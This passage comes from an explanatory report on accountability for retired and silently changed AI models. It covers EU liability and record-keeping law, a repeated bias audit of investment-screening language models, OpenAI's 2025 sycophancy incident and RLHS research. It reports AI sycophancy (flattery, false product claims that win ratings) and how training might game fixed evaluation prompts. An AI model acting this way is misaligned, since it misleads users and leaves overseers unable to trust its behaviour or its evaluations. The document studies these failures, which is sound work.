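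If proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify this lower standard, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The absence of the retired version could add to the difficulty, though no court has yet had the chance to decide whether it counts as such a difficulty under the new rules.

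Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, but they also need evidence to do so. A developer that has deleted its test results can't use them to show that the old version was safe, or to prove that nobody could have found the fault. A developer deciding what to delete therefore has to guess whether the files would help it or the claimant.

One successful claim may also make others easier. Under the recitals, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Customers of a fixed model version all use the same weights, so they might benefit from such a ruling. However, the EU had products such as life-sustaining medical devices in mind, and a model's behaviour also depends on each customer's instructions.

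### Differences between countries

The 27 EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws implementing the Product Liability Directive. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a count by the international law firm Reed Smith. Another twelve had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

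Missing the deadline matters to claimants because they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

The directive mostly bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but they can choose whether to allow the development risk defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, so a developer there could be liable for a fault that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden had drafted less demanding versions of the "excessive difficulties" test. If the directive permits this, which is unclear, someone harmed by a retired model might have an easier case in Sweden than in Germany.

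### What the AI Act makes companies keep

The AI Act places its record-keeping duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The duties discussed here apply to high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, which the Act lists in Annex III. Annex III also covers systems that rate the urgency of emergency calls. High-risk systems also include AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

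In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 18 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to keep documents for ten years after the system enters the market. These are the technical documentation, the provider's quality management records, its declaration that the system complies with EU law, and any decisions by outside assessment bodies or changes they approved. The provider keeps the documents for national authorities rather than for injured people, but because it holds them, a court hearing a compensation claim could order it to disclose the relevant ones. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes, each member state decides how the documents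 remain available.

Article 19 sets a much shorter minimum for logs. Ku and Siddiqui explain that providers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They add that neither article requires providers to keep the model callable. The ten-year documents can show how the provider designed and tested a system, but the short-lived logs are more likely to show what the system did in a particular case.

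Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, but these too cover documents and not weights. The developer must keep the model's technical documentation up to date. If the developer is based outside the EU, Article 54 requires its EU representative to keep a copy for ten years after the model enters the market.

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly, the power to order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents and to give it access to their systems. An order issued before a system is retired might allow reviewers to test it afterwards. But when harm takes years to appear, nobody may know in time that there is anything to preserve.

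### An emergency call in 2029

Suppose that in January 2028 a company launches a system that advises ambulance dispatchers on how urgent each call is. The system runs on another developer's general-purpose model. In March 2029 parents call about a baby who is struggling to breathe, and the system rates the call as non-urgent. The ambulance arrives late, but the baby seems to recover. In May 2029 the developer retires the model and the company withdraws the dispatch system.

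The child starts school in 2033, and doctors diagnose brain damage from a lack of oxygen. In February 2034 the parents learn from an ambulance service review how the system rated the call and that it often underestimated breathing problems in infants. They consult a lawyer the following year.

| What the parents need | Minimum period under the rules | Position in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| The right to claim | Three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable | Open until February 2037 |
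| The provider's technical and quality documents | Ten years from market entry | The provider must keep them until January 2038 |
| The system's log of the call | Six months, if the provider controls it | The provider could have deleted it in September 2029 |
| A working copy of the system | None | Depends on what the provider and the model's developer chose to keep |

The parents can sue both companies, and each may have to pay the full amount. If the ambulance service was also at fault, perhaps because a dispatcher ignored the crying on the line, that doesn't reduce what the companies owe the child. This spares the parents much of Thompson's problem of many hands, because they can leave the companies to dispute their shares of the blame afterwards.

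The technical documents might show that the provider never tested the system on calls about infants. If that persuades the court that the system was defective, the court would presume causation as long as the injury is typical of the defect. The provider could respond that the baby had been without oxygen before anyone called. Experts would want to replay the call and vary the details to find out whether a safer system would have rated it as urgent. The provider couldn't do that because it never had the underlying model's weights.

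The parents could also have less than three years to sue, because all claims normally expire ten years after a product enters the market. If the ambulance service's review had come in December 2037, they would have had only a few weeks to start proceedings. The expiry period rises to 25 years for people who couldn't sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear. That probably wouldn't help the parents, because they had the diagnosis in 2033. A child whose injury first appeared in 2040 could sue until January 2053, but the provider's duty to keep its documents would have ended in January 2038.

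If the company had launched the system in November 2027, just before the high-risk rules applied, the system would have been exempt until the company significantly changed its design. The amendment gives older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, but this one would have been retired by then, so its provider would never have had a duty to keep records under Article 18 or 19. The parents could still have sued under the Product Liability Directive, which already applied, but potentially with much less evidence.

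### Financial losses and bad information

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm, so the pension committee gets nothing from it. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Lost income counts if it results from an injury, but purely financial losses don't, so the directive wouldn't help pensioners whose fund ran short, an investor who followed bad advice or an air passenger in Moffatt's position.

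Even when advice causes an injury, the defendant may argue that the advice is not a product. The recitals of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive exclude information from the definition of a product, including the content of media files and e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the 1985 directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to relieve rheumatic pain, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product.

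A chatbot that gave the same tip would be harder to classify. Its answer is information, like the newspaper column, but software generates it, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Claimants will probably do better by identifying a fault in the system, such as a tendency to confuse minutes and hours, than by complaining about one wrong sentence. The dispatch system is an easier case than a general chatbot because rating calls is its whole purpose, and people expect it to do so safely.

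The European Commission planned a second law that might have covered some of the losses the directive leaves out. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, dealt with fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

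People with such claims can still rely on national law, but without the help with evidence that the proposal would have given them. The proposal would have removed only some of the pension committee's obstacles. The committee would still have had to prove fault, in a country whose law compensates purely financial losses caused by carelessness. French law often does, while German law generally doesn't.

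### How long liability should last

The EU argues for a time limit on liability because products age and safety standards rise, which would make unlimited liability unreasonable. A court in 2053 would have to judge a 2028 dispatch system by what the public could expect in 2028, even though systems would have improved for 25 years since then. Insurers also have to price claims that may be made decades later, so insurance could be expensive for a small company with one product.

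However, some injuries take longer than ten years to appear, and a short limit would leave the victim to pay for them. The current limit also gives early users more time to sue, because it runs from market entry rather than from the advice. Someone advised on the last day of a version that lasted the median 16 months has eight years and eight months left to sue. For the longest-lived version in Siddiqui's census, the figure is about six years and eight months. Counting from the date of the advice would treat users equally, but the developer wouldn't know when its last liability would end until it retired the model.

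A longer liability period affects the care developers take less than its length suggests. In the earlier calculation, a sanction 24 years away makes care worth only about 1.2 times its cost, even to an adviser certain to remain. If lost records cut the chance of detection to 30 per cent, that falls to about 0.4 times. A developer may also have closed by then. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody left to sue, but doesn't require them to.

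The 25-year limit is therefore easier to defend as help for victims than as a way of making developers careful. It would serve both purposes better if providers had to keep their documents for as long as people could sue, and storing test results for another 15 years would cost little.

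## A bias audit repeated after thirteen months

European law requires providers to keep test results, which describe a system as it was when tested. Regulators may rely on those results for much longer. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use AI hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which counts as evidence for up to a year. To find out whether a result stays accurate that long, Facchini, of the Technical University of Munich, ran the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available through the same service under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed.

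### How the audit worked

In the November 2026 preprint, Facchini imagines an investment fund that uses a language model to screen startups. Each prompt told the model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, described a startup with an AI language-learning tool, and asked whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university differed between prompts.

The 36 names suggested women and men from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were lower-ranked universities in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, in 5,400 calls. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

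Because the pitch stayed the same, a model that consistently offered some founders more money must have been responding to their names or universities. Every model gave more to founders from elite universities. Facchini doesn't claim that this premium is unfair, since education isn't a protected characteristic and investors may have economic reasons to favour these graduates. The study could follow the premium over time because it was large and appeared in every model.

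Some models invested much larger sums than others, so the study compares them using Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual amounts vary. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 invested an average of 16,950 euros more in founders from elite universities. The standard deviation was about 36,000 euros, so d was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

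### The model that kept its name

On 14 May 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini had used. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2.1 on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name in September, but later set its shutdown for 14 January 2027.

The second audit of GPT-4.1 used the same prompts as the first. It measured nine effects: the elite premium, the premium for women, five comparisons between groups of names and two between countries. Taken together, these had changed; if they hadn't, differences this large would appear only about five times in a thousand (p = 0.005). The elite premium fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. In 2025 the model had also favoured French names over White American ones (d = 0.30), but a year later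 that difference had vanished.

The evidence for any single change is weaker. If every call counts as a separate piece of evidence, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant (p = 0.029). But those thousands of calls used only 36 names, and an auditor wants to know how the model treats founders in general. When Facchini treated the names as the units of evidence, the p-value rose to 0.084. Correcting for the risk that one of nine effects would appear to change by luck raised it to 0.585. None of the nine changes remained statistically significant after both steps. The joint result may also be less certain than it looks, because its p-value matches that of a standard F-test, which can produce too many false positives with so few names.

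GPT-4.1 still favoured elite graduates, so the audit's main finding about the model remained true. The 2025 figure would have overstated the premium by about a quarter. Further tests made it unlikely that d had moved by as much as 0.20.

A third run, five weeks after the second, gave some idea of how much the model's results ordinarily vary. The elite premium was 0.38, and none of the nine effects had changed detectably since the second run. The elite premium had changed about ten times as much over a year as it did over the five weeks. For women's names, the two changes were about equal, so ordinary variation could explain the whole change over the year.

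Most of the fall in the elite premium came from the American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah dropped from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while Oxford's advantage over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin barely changed. Facchini found this while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, so it needs confirmation. If the finding is right, an auditor who had used only British universities would have concluded that the premium was stable.

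Nobody outside OpenAI can say why GPT-4.1 changed. The company says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect a model's output, but it doesn't publish dates that anyone could match to the audit. It could also have replaced the model, though a dated name is supposed to rule that out.

Claude Fable 5.1, which joined the audit in the second round, changed faster. Its premium rose from d = 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and the average gap nearly doubled from 36,709 euros. The change remained significant after the strict correction, and the version name Anthropic's service returned with each answer stayed the same. However, Facchini repeated the test only once for each model and can't tell whether this was a lasting change or unusually large random variation. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to halve its premium over the same five weeks, but its premium had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42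 within a single run in September, so its results may just be erratic.

Other researchers have found changes under a fixed name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version of Claude in June and again in August. One component of the bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used a name that OpenAI can redirect to newer versions, so they may have tested two different models. Models don't always change this much. Facchini cites a study of 18 biases in managers' decisions that found GPT-3.5's answers largely consistent between an early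 and a late version.

### The same premium in newer models

In September 2026 Facchini also tested a newer model from each of the four developers. Across all models and rounds, the study includes 16 runs of the original pitch, and the elite premium was positive in all of them, ranging from d = 0.17 to 0.88.

The October round added five pitches, including a physiotherapy app and an online market for second-hand children's clothes. Six models judged six pitches each, and the premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations. It passed the strict statistical test in 33, and all three failures were with GPT-5.6 Sol. The premium doesn't seem to depend on the language-learning pitch, although its size varied a lot between pitches.

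Facchini suggests that the bias persists because developers train their models on similar material, including records of investors who favoured elite graduates. The study doesn't test that explanation. It also doesn't report any developer trying to remove the premium, so it can't show whether the bias would survive an attempt to correct it.

The size of the premium changed between the old and new models, sometimes in opposite directions on different measures:

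| Original and successor | Premium (Cohen's d) | Average gap (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 and Mistral Large 3 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

For Mistral, the gap in euros shrank but d more than doubled, because the newer model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of 39,000 euros instead of 106,000. For OpenAI, the gap in euros nearly doubled but d fell slightly, because the newer model's amounts varied more. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could call the same successor better or worse than its predecessor, depending on which measure they chose.

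The full pattern of nine effects differed in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change survived the strictest correction.

### How DeepSeek's bias changed form

The two DeepSeek models rejected many startups, so they could favour elite graduates either by funding them more often or by giving them more money once funded. The older model did some of both. The newer one mostly funded them more often:

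| | DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the share of founders funded | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Gap in the amount among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Gap across all founders, counting a rejection as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

The overall funding rates imply that the older model funded about 62 per cent of founders from elite universities and 55 per cent of the others, while the newer model funded just over 90 per cent and 57 per cent. More than half of the older model's funding gap across all founders came from giving elite-university founders larger amounts, while about nine-tenths of the newer model's gap came from funding them more often.

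If the fund had responded to the 2025 audit by giving the same amount to every startup the model approved, it would have removed more than half of the gap with the old model but only about a tenth with the new one. The new model would still have rejected 43 per cent of founders from lower-ranked universities and fewer than 10 per cent of the rest. If a regulator had told the fund to report only the gap among funded founders, the fund could truthfully have announced that this gap had fallen by more than two-thirds.

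The 2025 audit correctly identified a preference for elite graduates. An investigator who used it to examine the successor would have looked for the right fault, but would have expected to find it mainly in the amounts.

An investigation of the pension committee's 7 per cent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose reviewers find that the retired model's answers never included the fact that healthy people are more likely to postpone their pensions, and that its successor's answers always do. The successor's recommendation could still be 7 per cent, because its answers could describe the problem without allowing for it in the calculation. The reviewers would have to test how the figure changes when they change the health of the people who postpone.

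### What providers promise about changes

In October 2026 Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of six companies. None of the contracts promised that a particular model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes to it. All of them reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Where the companies state minimum notice periods, they do so in documentation that they can edit at any time:

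| Company | Stated minimum notice for standard models | Notice given for the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2.1) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet needed (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unclear (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | None | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

None of these periods would cover the year for which a New York employer can rely on an audit. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the actual notice with the stated minimum, the company gave customers half that minimum.

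OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason for GPT-4.1. It gave users of GPT-5 exactly six months, so it doesn't always shorten the period. The comparison for Mistral assumes that the policy on the company's website in October already applied in February, when it announced the retirement.

Mistral may have given too little notice in another case. Under its *Model lifecycle policy*, even an experimental model gets a month's notice. But its changelog for 29 September 2026 lists OCR 4.0, a model for reading documents, as deprecated and due to retire the following day. Customers may have heard earlier in some other way.

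When a provider redirects a model's name to a newer model, an audit can become out of date without any interruption in service. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it 56 days later, on 8 October. Requests for the old name now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini had audited the older model 24 days before the switch. When Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June, it had recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of two replacements, and on 8 October it redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash too. A company that switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash and audited it in June would have had accurate results for about four months, and would then have been relying on a model it had never tested.

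Customers who choose a fixed version get more protection. Mistral promises not to update its standard models silently and warns that customers who use an alias may get silent updates. Anthropic promises to keep the same model behind a fixed name, but Facchini notes that this promise does not cover the infrastructure, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, for example, the company put Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. Anthropic published the date of that change, but companies generally publish the date of a replacement more reliably than the date of a change in how they run an existing model.

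### Matching a safety test to the model in use

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers and seven hosting services on what they disclose about changes to models after release. Their main test was whether an outsider could start with a model's answer and confirm which published safety evaluation applied to the system that wrote it. None of the nine developers made this possible.

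Seven of them published numerical safety results, and six compared successive versions, but hardly any connected those figures to a particular version that customers could use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers could request a version dated 7 August 2025. The report doesn't specify whether that is the version OpenAI tested. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could request, and some of its figures were the highest results from several internal versions.

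Eight of the nine developers kept a changelog, but only two used it to point out changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months across ten documented releases. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

Developers don't always allow independent testing of their models either. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict it in their terms of service. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, and they could interpret that restriction to cover some tests.

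Better records are technically possible. The hosting service Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from the deployed files. An auditor who records the hash can later confirm that the same files are still in use.

The scores measure only what companies publish. A developer could have excellent internal records and still score zero for the link between its answers and its safety tests. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Relying on one scorer limits the comparisons between companies more than it limits the main finding, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every company had scored zero.

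### How far the evidence goes

Facchini explains the audit results with a theory called "evidence anchoring". A bias that many models share can outlast any one of them, but an audit covers only the model the auditor tested. When another company controls that model, the audit can become outdated even though the bias continues.

The results fit this theory, but the first two rounds weren't an independent test of it. Facchini designed the 2025 audit to study investment decisions and developed the theory after seeing the results from both Septembers. Only the prediction that the premium would appear for every model and pitch came before the data used to test it, and it mostly held.

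It is also unclear how much of the difference between old and new models comes from replacement. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the only pair tested on the same day, and the change in their elite premium wasn't significant after correction. The other three pairs were tested a year apart, and the provider might have altered the original model in that time even if it hadn't replaced it.

The choice of successors also matters. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, and Mistral recommends Mistral Medium 3.5 for Mistral Large 2.1. The study used neither as the successor, and it paired Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which didn't exist when Google recommended a replacement. So in three of the four pairs, a customer who followed the company's advice would have moved to a different successor from the one in the study. The study also turned off the reasoning features of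 GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which a real fund might have left on.

Records from 2025 are incomplete. The software didn't save the version name that each service returned, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far when Facchini checked it. The saved code requests GPT-4.1, but nothing independently confirms which model replied. For the other three models, billing records from the time broadly match the number of words sent.

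This evidence comes from one task, screening startups, so it can't show how often other faults persist. The document analysis also depends on a single coder, who had help from a language model. Facchini drafted much of the paper with Claude models, including Fable 5.1, one of the models in the audit. The raw data and code are available for others to check.

The best-supported result is that the premium persisted across five developers. The evidence that DeepSeek's bias changed form is also convincing, because the gap in funding rates appeared again in October for all six pitches. The fall in GPT-4.1's premium is much less certain. Whether or not these results hold, the old audit was hard to repeat because three of the four models were no longer available where they had originally been tested.

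### The proposed remedies and their costs

One proposal is to test several models from a developer's range, or several generations, instead of one. A finding that language models favour elite graduates would have remained true throughout the study, but a fund would have learned little from it about its own model, because the premium varied from small to large. Such an audit could also miss a fault that exists in only one version. It also takes more work. The October round, with six models and six pitches, needed 36 times as many calls as an audit of one model with one pitch.

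Facchini also wants every answer to identify the model that produced it. Such a record would show which model replied in 2025. A version name alone wouldn't be enough, because Claude Fable 5.1 changed while its name stayed the same. The record would also need a code that changes whenever the provider alters the safety filters, settings or infrastructure. Providers would have to track these changes and reveal how often they make them, and customers would still have to trust that the codes were accurate.

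A third remedy is to repeat an audit whenever the model changes rather than once a year. Google released four Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026, so a company that adopted each one would have needed four audits in under four months. The model calls would probably cost less than analysing the results, and the company would also have to decide whether to keep using the tool in the meantime. If the new model is worse, the company may not be able to go back to the old one.

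Not every change needs a full audit, and Abraham and Bucknall propose different responses depending on what has changed:

- If a model gains a dangerous capability, or its abilities or refusals change substantially, the provider would have to repeat the full safety evaluation.
- If its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, the provider would have to update the documentation.
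- If the provider alters a component such as the system prompt or a safety filter, it would have to disclose this within a set period.

They also propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith, since a duty to disclose changes is less useful if nobody is allowed to check the disclosures. They expect providers to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. Providers could also train models to do well on the fixed prompts while their behaviour on other prompts drifts. Secret or rotating tests would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it.

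The organisation that uses a model will probably bear much of the cost of repeated audits, even though the provider decides when they are necessary. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must monitor the system for as long as it is in use. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model. A contract could require the provider to announce changes and keep the old version running until the customer has tested the new one. A large customer might be able to negotiate this, but a small one would probably have to accept the standard terms.

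Repeated tests could also make developers take later judgment more seriously. If criticism of a model lapses when its developer retires it, the developer may find it easier to wait than to fix the fault. Waiting doesn't help if auditors look for the same fault in every successor. But the auditors would need to measure it in more than one way, or a developer could improve the published number while the bias moved elsewhere, as it did between the two DeepSeek models.

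The simplest precaution is to save the test questions and reuse them, which takes almost no effort. Facchini could run the same audit a year later because the original code had saved every prompt in full. The pension committee's staff could likewise keep a few hundred questions about postponed pensions and put them to each new model before relying on it. This would let them check the model years before the fund's own results arrive.

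## What OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy error taught later models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the update made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days, published two explanations and trained its next models to avoid the fault. By contrast, Facchini didn't report any developer trying to remove the preference for elite graduates.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Flattery is the obvious form, but a model is also sycophantic if it gives in when a user insists on something false. OpenAI's update also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

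### How the update went wrong

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update on 24 April and finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fuller of OpenAI's two explanations. During reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others reflect whether people like it.

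The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 6 points ahead. If the ratings carry less than a third of the total weight, training rewards the honest reply. If they carry more, it rewards the flattering one, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

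OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on fixed test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, which had also helped cause the sycophancy.

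By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could restore that version because it still had it ready to run.

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about software and AI, found it "relatively thin" but compared the second explanation to a good engineering report on a service outage. In that second post, OpenAI promised to:

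- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- block a launch over behavioural problems even if user trials looked good
- let volunteers try some versions early
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Although outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, they can't easily tell whether it blocks bad launches, because an unreleased model leaves little public trace.

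### What tests of later models found

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 101 days after it began the rollback. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the new models' replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It expected this to have more effect than changing the system prompt, which it had done in April.

On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145. The standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which is 64 per cent lower, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040, which is 72 per cent lower. OpenAI also randomly sampled replies to real users in an early trial of the standard model. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

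The test messages and the real conversations gave similar results, which is reassuring. However, OpenAI had trained the models on a sycophancy score before using such scores to judge them. If its graders missed subtle flattery, the models could have learned to flatter subtly. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the April update it had withdrawn, so the figures don't show how much sycophancy had changed since that update.

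OpenAI then extended its tests to related problems. In an October 2025 addendum, it introduced a test for emotional reliance and compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. It had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

These results, including the 0.052 from 2025, are little help in judging a 2026 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18, but it also warns that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable, because the company's policies, graders and test questions change.

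Reducing sycophancy can also make a model too discouraging. Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. A model that discouraged every plan would do well on a test for flattery but would still give bad advice.

Independent evidence is weak and doesn't clearly support OpenAI's account. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a leaderboard from April 2026, gives GPT-5.2 a higher sycophancy rate (53) than the older GPT-4o (34). Wizwand collects results from elsewhere, and this comparison appears to use only 100 cases. SYCON-Bench tests whether a model gives in when a user keeps pressing a false claim, not whether it flatters people, so GPT-5.2 could be less flattering than GPT-4o and still give in more often.

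Users may not welcome a less sycophantic model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic, according to Surge AI, which runs human evaluations of AI models. A developer that relies heavily on user ratings could train sycophancy back into its models.

Even a reliable improvement on these tests wouldn't prove that people were getting better advice. OpenAI measured how often replies were sycophantic, but not what users did after reading them. The pension committee's staff could test for sycophancy straight away by telling the model that the chair favours 5, 7 or 9 per cent and checking whether its recommendation changes to match. But a model that recommended 7 per cent every time would pass this test even if 7 per cent were too high.

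### How a bad result can improve a successor

For a bad result to improve a later model, someone has to complete five steps. OpenAI finished the first four in under four months. The pension committee would have trouble with nearly all of them:

| Step | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | The 7 per cent pension rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the bad result | Three days | About five years |
| Connect it to the advice | Almost immediate | Depends on the committee's records |
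| Diagnose the cause | First full account after eight days | Needs the retired version or its test results |
| Create a test or training signal | In use by August 2025 | Quick, if the developer hears about the case |
| Check that the fix holds | Better scores in OpenAI's tests, mixed evidence elsewhere | Another five years for real results |

Users spotted the fault quickly because anyone could recognise it by reading a reply, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The 7 per cent figure looks equally reasonable whether it is right or wrong. More customers wouldn't help much, because a thousand committees given the same advice would all have to wait for their funds' results.

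OpenAI could connect the complaints to the update because they came within days of its release. The legislature would have to pay an actuary to separate the effect of the 7 per cent from everything else that had affected the fund over five years.

If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the lesson would reach a successor and last only about 17 per cent of the time. Waiting for real results to confirm the fix would extend the process to ten years.

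### Training on simulated consequences

One way to shorten the wait for feedback on advice is to simulate its consequences during training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, published three months before OpenAI's faulty update. The method addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its replies. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the model can influence that guess by sounding optimistic.

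A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution might value a suitable purchase at 1 and an unsuitable one at −1. If a chatbot wrongly claims that a television has 8K, and the customer is 90 per cent sure that the claim is true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Once the customer discovers the error, that value falls to −1. The false claim therefore raises ratings given before the discovery and lowers those given afterwards.

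Liang and colleagues therefore showed the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Their chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, but the customer couldn't. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and rated the chatbot. For each type of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training.

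They measured how well the customer actually did on a scale they called true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5. These are the shopping results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B:

| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
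|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

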